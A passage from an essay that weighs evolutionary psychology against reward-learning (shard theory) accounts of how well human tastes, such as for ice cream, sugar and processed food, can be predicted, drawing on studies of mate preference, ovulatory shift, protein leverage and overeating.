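This prediction meets most of the requirements for a forecast. It came before the result and specified a direction, and rival theories predicted other answers. A forecaster who gave each of the three answers an equal chance would need log₂(3), or about 1.6 bits, to pick the right one. But the theory may not beat a common-sense baseline, since anyone who has hesitated on a high diving board might have guessed the same thing. An evolutionary theorist who gave more weight to saving energy than to avoiding falls could also have predicted the reverse. Still, DeBruine notes that nobody had thought to test the idea in over 40 years, so the theory at least prompted the experiment. Jackson's later work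 has supported the general pattern. Scientific American reports experiments in which people overestimated vertical distances by 16% to 51%, and by more at greater heights.

Helping relatives can spread one's genes, but mating with close relatives harms offspring, so people should trust a face that resembles their own yet find it sexually unattractive. DeBruine tested this by using computer graphics to make an opposite-sex version of each participant's face. Participants rated their own version as more trustworthy than other people did, but less attractive for a one-night stand. The already known "halo effect", in which people credit attractive faces with other virtues, would have suggested that trust and attraction rise together.

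The most precise forecast, described by Costello and colleagues, concerns the curve of women's lower backs. Pregnancy moves a woman's centre of mass forward and strains the spine, and women have a wedge-shaped vertebra that helps them cope. The researchers reasoned that men should prefer the curve that best protects a pregnant woman from injury. They took the angle, 45.5 degrees, from the medical literature on spines, then asked men to rate altered pictures of women. The men preferred curves closest to 45.5 degrees. This is impressive because most evolutionary predictions give only a direction, not a number.

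### Flowers, cars and a doubtful method

Another study came closer to testing tastes for new things, because it included an object that no ancestor had seen. In *Peak of desire* (2008), the Yale psychologists Julie Huang and John Bargh proposed that people evolved a sensitivity to signs of ripeness because it helped them choose fertile mates. This sensitivity would be crude enough to affect how people judge other living things, so prompting people to think about mating should make them favour anything alive that is at its peak, and like it less when it is immature or declining.

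The Association for Psychological Science's *Primed For Ripeness* describes the experiments. Some volunteers read a passage from a novel about single women dating, while others read a dull description of the inside of a building. All of them then rated four photographs of the actress Jane Withers, taken at different ages from childhood onwards. Those who had read the novel passage favoured her in her prime, while the others had no strong preference. The next experiment used pictures of bananas, from green to spotted brown. Most people like yellow bananas best anyway, but the preference was stronger among those who had read the novel passage.

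The last experiment compared preferences for flowers, ranging from bud to full bloom to wilting, with preferences for cars, ranging from half-built to brand new to rusting. There were no cars in the ancestral environment, so Huang and Bargh predicted that reading the passage from the novel would strengthen the preference for flowers in bloom but not the preference for new cars. The results matched both predictions. The prediction about cars makes this a good test, because a passage that merely improved readers' mood or made them fussier should have affected their preferences for cars too.

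The method has a poor record. Psychologists call reading such a passage a "mating prime", and David Shanks and colleagues ran 15 replications of studies that used such primes to influence spending and risk-taking. None found a significant effect, and the average effect was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.11 standard deviations. Replication Index's *Replicability Report No.2* (2016) examined 92 published studies from 36 articles. All of them reported a success, counting results of borderline significance, although their statistical power suggested that at most about two thirds should have. The obvious explanation is that researchers published the studies that worked and adjusted some analyses to make the results significant.

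None of this tested ripeness directly, and Replication Index adds that it doesn't show evolutionary theory to be wrong. But the contrast between flowers and cars is informative only if reading about dating changes people's preferences at all. The forecast is well designed, but its result will remain uncertain until someone repeats the experiment in a large, preregistered study.

### The ovulatory shift

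The ovulatory shift hypothesis was for years one of the most prominent in evolutionary psychology. It assumes that a man can offer a woman help with raising children and good genes for them, but that the same man may not offer both. Researchers thought that masculine features signalled good health that children could inherit, but also less willingness to invest in a family. A woman might then do best by settling down with a reliable man and having an occasional affair with a masculine one. She would benefit from the masculine man's genes only if she conceived, which is possible on only a few days of each menstrual cycle. The hypothesis therefore predicted that women would be more attracted on those days to masculine faces, deep voices, symmetry and dominant behaviour, especially when thinking of a short-term partner.

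The prediction was bold because psychologists had assumed that a person's taste in faces stays much the same from week to week. Early results were encouraging. In 1999 Ian Penton-Voak and colleagues showed women five versions of a man's face, ranging from fairly masculine to fairly feminine, at two points in their cycles. Women preferred feminine faces at both points, but only half as strongly when they were most fertile as when they were least fertile. Dozens of similar findings followed, and DeBruine's 2009 article presents the shift as one of its three main examples of successful prediction.

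Doubts grew as researchers pooled the results. In 2014 one meta-analysis, covering 134 effects from 50 studies, found small shifts in women's preferences when they judged men as short-term partners. Another, covering 58 studies, found no significant shift towards the supposed signs of good genes. Many of the original studies had very few participants and estimated fertility by asking women when their last period had started.

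Jones, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *No Compelling Evidence that Preferences for Facial Masculinity Track Changes*, tried to fix both problems. Earlier studies that tested the same women repeatedly and found an effect had 40 participants on average. This one tested 584 women, most of them at least five times, and measured hormones in their saliva. Women generally preferred masculine faces, particularly for short-term relationships, but among those not taking hormonal contraceptives, the preference did not rise or fall with their hormone levels. If the hypothesis were right, women on the pill should have shown a weaker preference, but theirs was slightly stronger. DeBruine co-wrote the study and so helped to overturn an example from her own article.

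Studies using other methods found similar results. Costello and colleagues describe a study that used urine tests to detect ovulation in 157 women. The women found men in general more attractive on fertile days, but showed no special preference for masculine men. Lee, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that sociosexual orientation moderates effects of conception probability*, tested whether a shift toward masculine men might still occur mainly in women who are open to casual sex. They found no sign of this in three samples of 2,304, 483 and 339 women, although they tested each woman only once and relied on self-reported cycle data.

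Researchers have not entirely abandoned the hypothesis. Bressan (2019), in *Confounds in “Failed” Replications*, argues that design flaws invalidated several of the failed replications in a well-known reproducibility project. *Time perception of attractive male faces and voices* (2025) still describes the debate as ongoing. Steven Gangestad, who helped originate the hypothesis, concluded with colleagues in 2023 that the early claims were probably too bold, though they doubt that every proposed shift is exactly zero. That seems fair, since the best evidence on masculine faces is against any shift large enough to matter, and any effect for the other traits is probably small.

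### Testable, but how accurate?

Costello and colleagues present this history as a success for the field, because evolutionary psychologists made a risky prediction, tested it properly and gave it up. The history does counter Gould and Lewontin's complaint that such theories are never rejected. But it gives little reason to trust the field's forecasts. The reasoning behind the hypothesis was coherent, and Costello and colleagues still call it compelling, yet it led to a wrong prediction. Someone who scored the field in 2009 would also have credited it with dozens of successes that later evidence undermined.

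The same article shows how easily the protective belt can accommodate a failed prediction. Intelligence is highly heritable and women value it in a partner, so the hypothesis seems to predict that women will prefer clever men on fertile days. Costello and colleagues say that such a shift would have counted as major support. Researchers found no shift, but one possible explanation is that intelligence takes time to notice and so may not affect short-term choices. This may be true, but a success would have supported the hypothesis more than the failure counted against it.

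In another case, changes to the protective belt improved the theory, as Lakatos wanted. In 1990 Buss and a colleague predicted that calling a rival promiscuous would put off potential mates in every situation. Later work suggested that the rumour hurts a woman whose rival wants a long-term partner, but could make her more attractive to men who want something brief. The revised theory is more detailed and makes new predictions, but a forecaster who had relied on the original would still have been wrong about brief encounters.

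Nobody has listed every prediction the field has made and worked out what share came true. Costello and colleagues chose their three refuted hypotheses because the refutations were convincing, and they name about a dozen well-supported ones, including disgust as a defence against disease and women's memory for where things are. The ratio of these two counts doesn't measure the field's success rate. They also call for more precision, and recommend replacing verbal theories with mathematical models that require researchers to state their assumptions.

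Costello and colleagues also make the same charge against a rival, social role theory, which explains differences between men and women by the roles society gives them. Its proponents predicted that many of these differences would shrink as societies became more equal, but several have grown. The criticism is reasonable, but the proponents of social role theory did make a prediction, while Costello and colleagues mainly offer an evolutionary explanation of the result, that people in freer and richer societies can act on their inclinations.

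### Buller's and Smith's objections

In Scientific American's *Evolution of the Mind*, the philosopher David Buller doubts that knowledge of our ancestors' lives could yield precise predictions. He argues that we can be certain our ancestors had to attract mates, but every species that mates has the same problem, and species solve it differently. Male bowerbirds build decorated bowers, male hangingflies offer dead prey and male sedge warblers sing. We therefore can't infer from such a broad problem which solution humans evolved. A more exact description of the problem would help, but it would be speculation, because fossils preserve very little of early social life and living hunter-gatherers differ widely from one another.

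Biologists can often fill such gaps by comparing related species, but the other members of the human lineage are extinct, and chimpanzees lack many of the traits in question. Buller adds that genes selected long ago may produce different minds when people grow up in modern surroundings. For forecasting, the dilemma is that broad predictions are unlikely to be wrong but not very informative, while specific ones depend on facts about the past that nobody has.

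Buller also thinks researchers neglect rival explanations. Buss predicted that men would mind a partner's sexual infidelity more than women do, and that women would mind emotional infidelity more than men do, because a deceived man risks raising another man's child while a woman risks losing her partner's support. Questionnaires repeatedly found this difference. But both sexes might share one kind of jealousy, which responds to whatever seems to threaten the relationship. Many people believe that women rarely have sex without emotional attachment, so a woman's affair seems more threatening to them than a man's. Buller thinks this also explains why only about a quarter of German men, who live in a more relaxed sexual culture, find sexual infidelity worse than emotional infidelity.

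Costello and colleagues list the sex difference in jealousy among their best-supported findings, and the difference does seem to be real, but that doesn't settle what causes it. In *On the Verifiability of Evolutionary Psychological Theories* (2002), Conway and Schaller argue that evolutionary theories are just as falsifiable as others in psychology but harder to confirm. To accept an ordinary theory, readers must be convinced that it describes a process in the mind and that no rival fits the results as well. For an evolutionary theory, they must also be convinced that a particular history produced the process. If each step is 80% convincing, a reader is 64% convinced after two steps (0.8 × 0.8) and 51% convinced after three.

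The philosopher Subrena Smith goes further in *Is Evolutionary Psychology Possible?* (2020), arguing that the field as currently practised is impossible. She says evolutionary psychologists must match a mechanism in today's minds with one that ancestors had and that selection favoured for the same function. She calls this the matching problem, and argues that they can't solve it because thoughts leave no fossils.

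Costello and colleagues reply that geology and cosmology also study a past that no one can visit, by predicting what should be observable now. If disgust evolved to protect us from disease, for example, it should respond more to signs of infection than to harmless things, and it does. This is a good answer to the claim that such hypotheses are untestable, but a less complete answer to Smith, because a successful prediction about people today can't show that their ancestors had the same mechanism.

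A forecaster can largely ignore that last dispute. A correct prediction of what people will like still counts, even if it came from a mistaken story about the past. Buller's dilemma is harder to avoid, because it concerns whether the past can supply enough detail for a useful prediction.

### Mostly familiar things

The successes suggest that evolutionary psychology can sometimes predict human tastes, but nearly all of them concern responses to things our ancestors also encountered, such as steep drops, relatives, rivals and signs of disease. The car park study used a modern structure to test how people respond to the ancient danger of falling. The study of women's backs predicted men's preference to within a fraction of a degree, but for a feature men had always been able to see.

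DeBruine's computer-made faces come closest to an exception, since participants had never seen them before and the prediction was about attraction. The reasoning worked because the faces looked like those of close relatives. In the ripeness experiments, the car was the only object without an ancestral counterpart, and Huang and Bargh predicted that thoughts of mating would make no difference for it.

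Predicting ice cream would have required saying what new thing people would want, and how much, before anyone had made it. The defenders' examples include almost no forecasts of that kind, apart from some tests with erotica and food.

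## The view that tastes follow from reward and learning

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks the rewards of eating ice cream explain the taste for it. When someone eats ice cream, reward circuits in their brain fire, and they become more inclined to eat it again. Evolution built the circuits and the rules by which the brain learns from them, but the taste forms within one lifetime. If that is right, the aliens who guessed that humans would like bear fat would have done better to study living people than their ancestors.

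Pope developed the general theory with Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarises it. Past rewards form "shards", which influence decisions in certain situations. If a person finds it rewarding to see a friend smile, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet up or tell a joke. *shard theory is it true for humans*, an essay that checks the theory against psychology and neuroscience, retells Pope and Turner's example of a baby who enjoys juice. The baby learns to grab the pouch, then to move around looking for it, and eventually to work out where it might be.

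### From the first mouthful to a preference

People can learn to like ice cream only by eating it, so the account predicts that tastes will follow what people have eaten. Identical twins who grow up in countries with different food should end up liking different things.

Pope says the brain's reward circuits respond to sugar, fat and salt in complicated ways that depend on hunger and mood. A forecaster who knows what activates these circuits can predict whether someone will like a first mouthful. One of Pope's readers thought it might be harder to predict that people stop eating ice cream rather than continue until they die. Knowing how the gut works helps predict this. *Learning of food preferences* (Berthoud, Morrison and colleagues, 2021) describes hungry rats whose food drains out of the stomach before they can digest it. The rats go on eating for hours, but they stop if researchers put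 a small amount of food into the small intestine.

The brain then has to work out which of the preceding thoughts, actions and sensations deserve credit for the reward, a problem called credit assignment. *Habits in Pavlovian learning* describes the usual experiment, in which animals get a neutral flavour such as almond together with sugar, and later strongly prefer it to a flavour that came without sugar. A forecaster who knew which flavour each animal had received with sugar could predict its choice, although nothing in the species' history favours almond.

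Finally, the person starts to seek out situations where they can eat the food again. Pope adds that this makes such foods profitable, so sellers keep developing products that bring customers back. The account therefore predicts that the food supply will shift towards whatever rewards people most, but not what the products will be.

### Why Pope leaves the ancestors out

Pope denies that ancestral life is part of anyone's training data. The genome sets up a brain and its learning rules, and the brain then acquires knowledge, habits and preferences through experience. Selection acts on the genome, so a child doesn't inherit a parent's learned tastes and has to learn afresh, perhaps with the parent's help.

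Pope therefore argues that ancestral hunters and modern shoppers are separate learners who started with similar equipment, and that each group came to like the food that rewarded it, whether gazelle or ice cream. On this account, it is misleading to say that evolution trained humans to want gazelle and that they switched to ice cream when their surroundings changed. It would be surprising if a hunter who had only ever eaten gazelle and berries longed for ice cream.

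Pope accepts that genes directly set up some circuits, such as those that control the heartbeat or pull a hand off a hot stove. But he and Turner doubt that genes can install a preference for anything the brain must first learn to recognise. Genes can't act directly on the idea of a friend or of death, because it has no predictable location in the brain, so they must work through cruder signals such as sweetness and pain. For this reason, one defender of the theory expected to find most of evolutionary psychology implausible, but admitted to having read little of it.

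Pope and Turner disagree with the evolutionary psychologists about how much genes can specify. If men have an inborn preference for a spinal curve of about 45.5 degrees, genes can specify more than Pope and Turner suppose. But men might have learned that preference, and the results of the study of altered pictures fit either explanation. Tinbergen's gull chicks peck at red-tipped bills soon after hatching, so genes can specify a response to at least a rough visual cue.

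A reader objected that political attitudes are partly heritable, which suggests that genes shape quite specific views. The reply was that mathematical ability is probably heritable too, although our ancestors had little use for it. Genes can affect how a brain learns without specifying what it learns, so a heritable taste need not be inborn.

*shard theory is it true for humans* accepts that learning from reward resembles the conditioning that psychologists study, but instead criticizes shard theory for neglecting "top-down" influences, by which general beliefs and goals shape what a person values. For example, a forecaster who tracked only rewards would miss that someone who becomes a vegetarian on principle may come to find bacon disgusting without ever having had a bad experience with it.

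### A first guess and a later correction

Digestion is slow, so by the time the gut detects a meal's nutritional value, the eater has done many other things. This makes it hard to learn which action led to the benefit, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem. Dayan (2022), in *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, proposes that the pleasure of tasting is the brain's early estimate of a food's value, which signals from the gut later confirm or cancel. Neuroscientists call this pleasure "liking" and the motivation to get more "wanting".

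The early guess seems to be partly built in. *Food reward in the obese and after weight loss* reports that infants born without most of the forebrain still make the typical facial expressions when they taste something sweet. The later signal also matters, since Berthoud and colleagues report that mice lacking key parts of the taste system still eat and gain weight.

Dayan models this with a standard learning rule, which a simplified version with a single delay can illustrate. Let *L* be the immediate pleasure of a food and *N* its nutritional worth. The eater learns two numbers, both starting at zero: *A*, the appeal of the food on sight, and *C*, a correction to the pleasure of tasting it. Each serving changes them by 40% of the current error:

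- *A* rises by 0.4 × (*L* + *C* − *A*)
- *C* then rises by 0.4 × (*N* − *L* − *C*)

With Dayan's values for three imaginary foods, the appeal on sight develops as follows:

| Food | After 1 serving | After 2 | After 3 | After 5 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very sweet, no nutrition (*L* = 2, *N* = 0) | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0 |
| Not sweet, very nutritious (*L* = 0, *N* = 2) | 0 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 1.33 | 2 |
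| Moderate in both (*L* = 1, *N* = 1) | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 1 |

The sweet food without nutrition ranks first for three servings and then drops. Dayan knew of no experiment that had tested these three foods together, so the ranking is a fairly specific forecast. Because Dayan's learner starts out like the forest animal that liked sweetness and ends up like the one that liked feeling full, a forecaster also has to say when a given preference will hold.

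Ice cream is both pleasant and high in energy, so people should like it quickly and keep liking it. Diet drinks fit the model less well, because many people drink them for years even though they supply almost no energy. Caffeine may explain some of this, but not why people keep drinking caffeine-free versions.

### Why ice cream triggers the reward

The main objection to Pope's account is that it predicts liking only once somebody knows that the new food is rewarding. Pope says that one can easily predict a person's liking for ice cream by looking at which of their actions led to reward. But by then the person has eaten ice cream and the forecaster has seen the response. The method can predict that the person will want ice cream again, which would be useful to a food company, but the aliens had to predict the liking before anyone had tasted ice cream.

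One critic thought Yudkowsky would tell almost the same story as Pope, with one difference. Pope says selection favoured circuits that made our ancestors seek out "such food sources", meaning foods high in sugar, fat and salt. The phrase covers both honey and ice cream, but our ancestors encountered only honey. Circuits that respond to ice cream and circuits that ignore it would have served them equally well. So although Pope sees no need for a surprising generalization in the learner, one may have happened earlier, when selection produced circuits that respond to ice cream rather than circuits that ignore it.

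Pope replied that evolution's "intent" doesn't matter, because evolution could not choose what modern people eat or correct the rewards they get from it. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that individuals learn in an unsurprising way, but it doesn't explain why their reward circuits respond as they do.

A nutrient's usefulness doesn't always predict how rewarding it is. Fructose, a sugar found in fruit, can taste sweeter than glucose and gives the liver material for making fat. Yet Dayan notes that it apparently produces little of the gut signal that makes animals want more. Someone reasoning from our ancestors' need for energy would probably have predicted the opposite.

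Describing the circuits in ordinary language doesn't help much either. *the era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment*, an essay with a similar view of the brain, lists innate rewards such as eating when hungry, avoiding pain and feeling liked, but cautions that these phrases only approximate what circuits in the hypothalamus do. A forecaster who knows only that eating when hungry is rewarding can't tell whether people will prefer frozen cream to honeyed fat.

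The gap is smaller for a coarse forecast. Berthoud and colleagues say that omnivores have only a few inborn biases about food, such as an attraction to sweetness and an avoidance of bitterness, and learn the rest. This short list makes it easy to guess that a new sweet food will be rewarding, but it is harder to predict how much coldness and texture will add to the reward.

### Foods nobody has tried

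The account also explains little about why people try new things. In Pope's version, people "explore" and come across ice cream, but someone had to make the first batch before anyone could be rewarded for eating it.

Learning can explain part of this if a reward for one thing carries over to similar things. *Added flavors* describes how people come to associate the flavour of strawberries with the nutrients in the fruit. That association can then make a strawberry-flavoured product appealing, even if its nutrients are quite different. Similarly, someone who likes cream, sugar and cold drinks has reason to try ice cream.

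How far a liking carries over to similar things is an open question. One of Pope's critics imagined a child who learns from ice cream to like licking cold things and then licks a metal pole in winter. Most children don't make this mistake, but the theory doesn't predict which similarities will count.

Pope's account also differs from the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect a sufficiently capable creature to invent whatever its mechanism responds to most. Pope describes cooks and customers moving from one rewarding food to a similar one, with each step providing evidence about the next. A forecaster who watches this process should therefore get better at predicting the next step, unless someone skips many steps at once.

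### Chilli, coffee and strong cheese

Most people dislike their first taste of black coffee, and chilli burns the mouth, yet both are popular. If tastes follow from reward and learning, some later reward must outweigh the bad start. The caffeine in coffee is an obvious candidate, as are the fat and protein in strong cheese, which people come to like even though it smells of decay. Berthoud and colleagues report that nutrients in the gut can turn an inborn aversion to bitter or sour flavours into a strong preference. Conversely, animals come to dislike a food if they fall ill after eating it, even when the food didn't cause the illness.

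The evidence in people is weaker. In *Postingestive reward acts through behavioral reinforcement and is conserved in obesity*, Ribeiro, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) added maltodextrin, a bland carbohydrate, to one flavour of yogurt, which gave a serving about 100 extra calories. They added a thickener with almost no calories to the other flavour so that the textures matched. When 33 tasters tried to pick the odd yogurt out of three, 36% succeeded, about as many as would by guessing.

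Another 52 volunteers then ate each flavour at home on two days. Afterwards they ate relatively more of the flavour that had come with calories, but didn't rate it more pleasant. This shift occurred only in people who had not already favoured that flavour. A further 61 people, including patients with obesity and patients who had had weight-loss surgery, also ate more of the flavour paired with calories without rating it higher.

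This supports the claim that reward strengthens behaviour, but it makes the word "taste" ambiguous, because a forecaster could be right about what people will eat and wrong about what they will say they enjoy. In *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala*, Rolls argues that liking and wanting normally go closely together, so the size of the gap between them in everyday life is disputed.

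Jakobsen, Byrne and Andersen (2026), in *A Comparison of Mere-Exposure, Flavor–Flavor and Flavor–Nutrient Learning Strategies*, tested whether Danish adults could learn to like fava beans. Seventy participants were to eat 12 servings at home over three weeks. One group ate them plain, another with a barbecue spice they already loved, and a third with rapeseed oil that added about 120 calories. All of them rated plain beans before and after, on a ten-point scale:

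| Group | People | Average change in liking |
|---|---|---|
| Plain beans | 22 | +1.32 |
| Beans with barbecue spice | 25 | −0.24 |
| Beans with oil | 23 | −0.22 |

A simple reward account would predict that the plain beans came last, since the other groups got the same beans plus something enjoyable or nourishing. Familiarity seems to have mattered more than the added reward.

However, the comparison isn't entirely fair. The plain group had already eaten exactly the food used in the final test, while the others may have noticed that something was missing from it. All five people who dropped out were in the plain group, and they may have been those who disliked the beans most. The study was too small to detect modest effects. Still, Jakobsen and colleagues note that other comparisons have also favoured plain exposure, and that learning from nutrients has been hard to demonstrate in people.

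The plain group's new liking didn't extend to butter beans, whose ratings rose by a statistically insignificant 0.27 points. So knowing that someone had learned to like one kind of bean wasn't enough to safely predict their opinion of another.

Chilli is the hardest of the three cases to explain. The amounts people eat supply hardly any energy, and it contains nothing comparable to caffeine. Perhaps people learn to like it because it comes with nourishing meals, their families approve, or they eat it often. Shard theory can accommodate all of these explanations, since it counts a friend's smile as a reward. But a theorist who can always find some reward after the fact is in the same position as one who can always find an ancestral problem. To predict a new taste like the one for chilli, someone would have to measure the reward before the taste formed.

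### What separates the three views

Much of the disagreement is about what information a forecaster may use and how specific a prediction must be to count as a success.

| View | What the forecaster may use | Grain at which its holders claim success |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | What selection rewarded and how ancestors behaved | Only very broad outcomes, and no particular new taste |
| Costello and colleagues | Ancestral problems, plus assumptions about how the mind solves them | Usually the direction of a difference, occasionally a number |
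| Pope | A living person's reward circuits, learning rules and experiences | A particular food, once it has rewarded that person |

Yudkowsky, Soares and Pope could all be right about ice cream. Picking the favourite from 1,000 new foods takes 10 bits of information, and reasoning about ancestors might supply 3. Yudkowsky and Soares could say that such reasoning couldn't supply the other 7, and Pope could reply that a tasting session would supply most of them.

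Two disagreements would remain. Pope and the evolutionary psychologists disagree about how much detail genes can build into a preference, and experiments on people and animals can test this. Pope and Yudkowsky disagree about whether a forecaster will see the first responses to a new thing in time to act on them. A company with a new dessert can easily do this by handing out samples before it builds the factory.

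## The record on processed food

Food is a good test of evolutionary predictions because researchers can weigh what people eat and we know when several of the predictions were made. The broadest prediction is that people who have never had refined sugar will like it immediately. The most exact is a 2005 rule for how much more people eat when their food contains less protein.

### First contact with sugar

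The anthropologist Stephen Wooding argues in Sapiens' *Is a “Sweet Tooth” Genetic?* that people like sweetness because it signalled energy to their ancestors. If so, they should like it without having to learn to, and newborns do. *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits*, a twin study, cites several experiments in which babies responded to sweet tastes with pleased expressions and sucking. But the observer at the children's birthday party would also have predicted that newborns like sweetness.

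People whose ancestors ate very little sugar for many generations would be a harder test. The ckbk reference article *The Nature of Sugar, Culturally Speaking* reports that Inuit in Alaska and Canada liked table sugar the first time they tried it. They apparently kept eating it even though it upset their digestion, which would be surprising because animals usually come to dislike a food that makes them ill.

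The evidence is weaker than it sounds. *Sucrose, lactose, and glucose tolerance in northern Alaskan Eskimos* (Bell, Draper and Bergan, 1973), one of the two studies the article cites, tested digestion rather than liking. Bell and colleagues gave 50 grams of sucrose to several Iñupiat adults who had already reported trouble with sweets. Six had severe diarrhoea and their blood sugar hardly rose, which suggests they could not break the sucrose down. The participants must have eaten sweets before, so the study can't show how anyone reacted to a first taste.

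A study of Inuit in Greenland even seems to point the other way. In *Food Reward after a Traditional Inuit or a Westernised Diet*, participants spent four weeks on one of the two diets, then rated pictures of foods and chose between foods. Both groups liked sweet foods less than savoury ones, and fatty sweet foods appeared to come last of four categories. However, participants did these tasks after a glucose tolerance test, which normally involves drinking a very sweet solution, so they may have had enough sweetness for the day.

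The Arctic case also shows that an evolutionary forecast could go wrong by relying on too short a history. The genes for the sweet receptor are hundreds of millions of years old, and a few thousand years of eating seal is probably too short a time to lose them. Someone who knew only that the Iñupiat had lived mainly on meat and fish for many generations might have predicted that they would be indifferent to sugar, since Wooding notes that many carnivores have lost the use of a gene needed to taste it because their ancestors didn't need it. Salt is less clear-cut, since an account by the explorer Vilhjalmur Stefansson, reposted by Born to Eat Meat, describes Inuit who disliked salted food.

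### The protein leverage hypothesis

In 2005 Stephen Simpson and David Raubenheimer, who study how animals balance their diets, made the more unusual prediction that people will eat more calories if fat and carbohydrate dilute the protein in their food. Animals from insects to monkeys regulate their protein intake more tightly than their intake of fat or carbohydrate. If people do the same, they will keep eating until they have had enough protein. Simpson and Raubenheimer called this protein leverage and proposed that it had helped to cause the rise in obesity.

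Suppose someone normally eats 2,000 kcal a day, of which 15%, or 300 kcal, is protein. If this amount of protein is a fixed target, total intake must equal 300 kcal divided by the protein share of the diet. At 10% protein, the person has to eat 300 ÷ 0.10 = 3,000 kcal.

Leverage can also be partial. Researchers then describe total intake as proportional to the protein share raised to some power, where −1 means a fixed target and 0 means that protein makes no difference. Raubenheimer and Simpson (2023), in *Protein appetite as an integrator in the obesity system*, put the figure from human trials at about −0.3. The two versions give very different intakes for the same person:

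| Protein share of diet | Intake with a fixed target | Intake with leverage of −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1,200 kcal | 1,720 kcal |
| 15% | 2,000 kcal | 2,000 kcal |
| 12% | 2,500 kcal | 2,140 kcal |
| 10% | 3,000 kcal | 2,260 kcal |
| 5% | 6,000 kcal | 2,780 kcal |

Only the direction of the effect counts as a forecast, because the fixed target is the simplest form of the idea and the figure of −0.3 came from the trials.

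Gosby, Conigrave and colleagues ran the first of three randomised trials designed to test the hypothesis (*Testing Protein Leverage in Lean Humans*, 2011). They housed 22 lean people in Sydney for three four-day periods and served them diets with 10%, 15% or 25% protein. They made three versions of each of 28 foods, equally tasty and with equal energy per gram, so participants couldn't tell which diet they were on. People ate 12% more energy on the 10% protein diet than on the 15% diet, as predicted, and 70% of the extra came from snacks. But they did not eat less on the 25% diet than on the 15% diet, and Raubenheimer and Simpson acknowledge this was not what they had predicted.

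Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *Developmental contributions to macronutrient selection*, repeated the design in Jamaica with 63 adults who had survived severe malnutrition as children. For three days, participants chose freely among foods with 10%, 15% and 25% protein. Their diets averaged 14.7% protein, compared with the 16.7% expected from random choice. The researchers then assigned each person to one protein level for five days, and energy intake rose steadily as protein fell from 25% to 10%. They caution that some participants may not have been in a stable metabolic state at the start.

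In the third trial, in Maastricht, 79 people ate meals with 5%, 15% or 30% protein for 12 days at a time. They ate least at 30%, as predicted, but no more at 5% than at 15%. To reach a fixed protein target, they would have had to eat three times as much at 5% as at 15%. Raubenheimer and Simpson suggest that protein leverage stops working somewhere below 10% protein, and point to similar limits in rodents. This is reasonable, since nobody can eat 6,000 kcal a day for long, but a forecaster who had not specified the limit beforehand would have been wrong.

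These three trials allow a rough score for the hypothesis. They contain six comparisons between neighbouring protein levels, and in four of them people ate more on the diet with less protein. Suppose a believer in the hypothesis had given that outcome a probability of 80% each time, with 10% for no difference and 10% for the reverse, while a forecaster with no theory gave each outcome a third. The believer scores about 1.3 bits more than the forecaster for each success and about 1.7 bits less for each failure, a total lead of about 1.6 bits. The lead is about 2.8 bits over a forecaster who thinks that people regulate energy and so gives 60% to no difference and 20% to each alternative. This second comparison is fair because most research on appetite had concentrated on energy.

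Later evidence is mixed. A compilation of 38 trials found that people generally ate more calories as protein fell from 30% to 10%, whether fat or carbohydrate replaced it. *Dietary Macronutrient Composition and Protein Concentration for Weight Loss Maintenance* followed 1,518 adults who had lost weight, and those with less protein in their diet ate more and regained more weight over the next year. But people who choose high-protein diets may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a trial.

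Some experiments have not shown the predicted effect. In one, changing the protein in a single day's lunch and dinner made no difference. A recent trial by Kwok and colleagues, described in *Protein Decoys, Alcohol, and Energy Intake*, gave 19 people white wine followed by crisps and dip with either about 5% or about 17% protein. They ate the same amount of both. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because the session lasted only two and a half hours and 5% is below the level at which leverage supposedly stops working. But it suggests that adding protein to snacks won't reliably make people eat less of them at one sitting.

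Although the idea came from animals, the effect in mice seems to be small. *Dietary macronutrient content and energy intake in the mouse* gives a strength of only −0.07. At that strength, cutting protein from 25% to 10% raises a mouse's energy intake by about 7% if the food's energy per gram stays the same. Intake rises much more when fat replaces the protein gram for gram, which the paper cites in defense of the hypothesis, but most of the additional rise comes from the energy in the fat and very little from the mouse eating more food.

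Protein leverage is still the best forecast in this field. It was published in 2005, it predicted a direction that rival theories did not, and researchers tested it in experiments designed for the purpose. Its claim about obesity is less impressive, because obesity rates were already high by then. It also mainly predicts how much people eat, not what they like.

### Five hundred extra calories

Nutrition researchers use the term "ultra-processed" for industrial products made mostly from cheap refined ingredients and additives and containing little whole food. *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues, 2019) reports the first randomised trial of whether such food makes people overeat. Twenty adults lived in a hospital ward for four weeks, eating an ultra-processed diet for two weeks and an unprocessed one for the other two, in random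 order. One ultra-processed lunch was quesadillas, refried beans and diet lemonade, according to Michigan Public's *It's Not Just Salt, Sugar, Fat* (2019). The kitchen served about twice as much as each person needed and matched the diets for energy, sugar, fat, fibre and salt. Participants could eat as much or as little as they wanted.

Participants ate 508 kcal a day more on the ultra-processed diet and gained 0.9 kg, and they lost the same amount on the unprocessed diet. The extra energy came from carbohydrate and fat, while protein intake differed by only 2 kcal a day.

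Protein leverage predicts the constant protein intake, but the diets differed too little in protein for it to explain the whole result. The ultra-processed food was 14.0% protein and the unprocessed food 15.6%. Hall and colleagues calculated that perfect leverage could account for at most about half of the extra energy. With the partial leverage of −0.3 found in the protein trials, the same difference would add only about 80 kcal to a daily intake of 2,500.

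Raubenheimer and Simpson reply that the diets people actually ate differed more, with 16.4% protein against 19.9%. But anyone who eats 500 kcal more without eating more protein gets a smaller share of their calories from protein, whatever the reason for overeating. The larger gap therefore follows from the overeating and can't explain it.

Pleasure did not explain the result either. Participants rated the two diets about equally pleasant and familiar, although several earlier books had suggested that manufacturers engineer food to be abnormally appealing, much like the giant blue eggs. The ratings may have been too crude to detect a difference, or people may be able to be led to eat more of something without enjoying it more, as with the yogurts that had extra calories.

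### Looking for the cause

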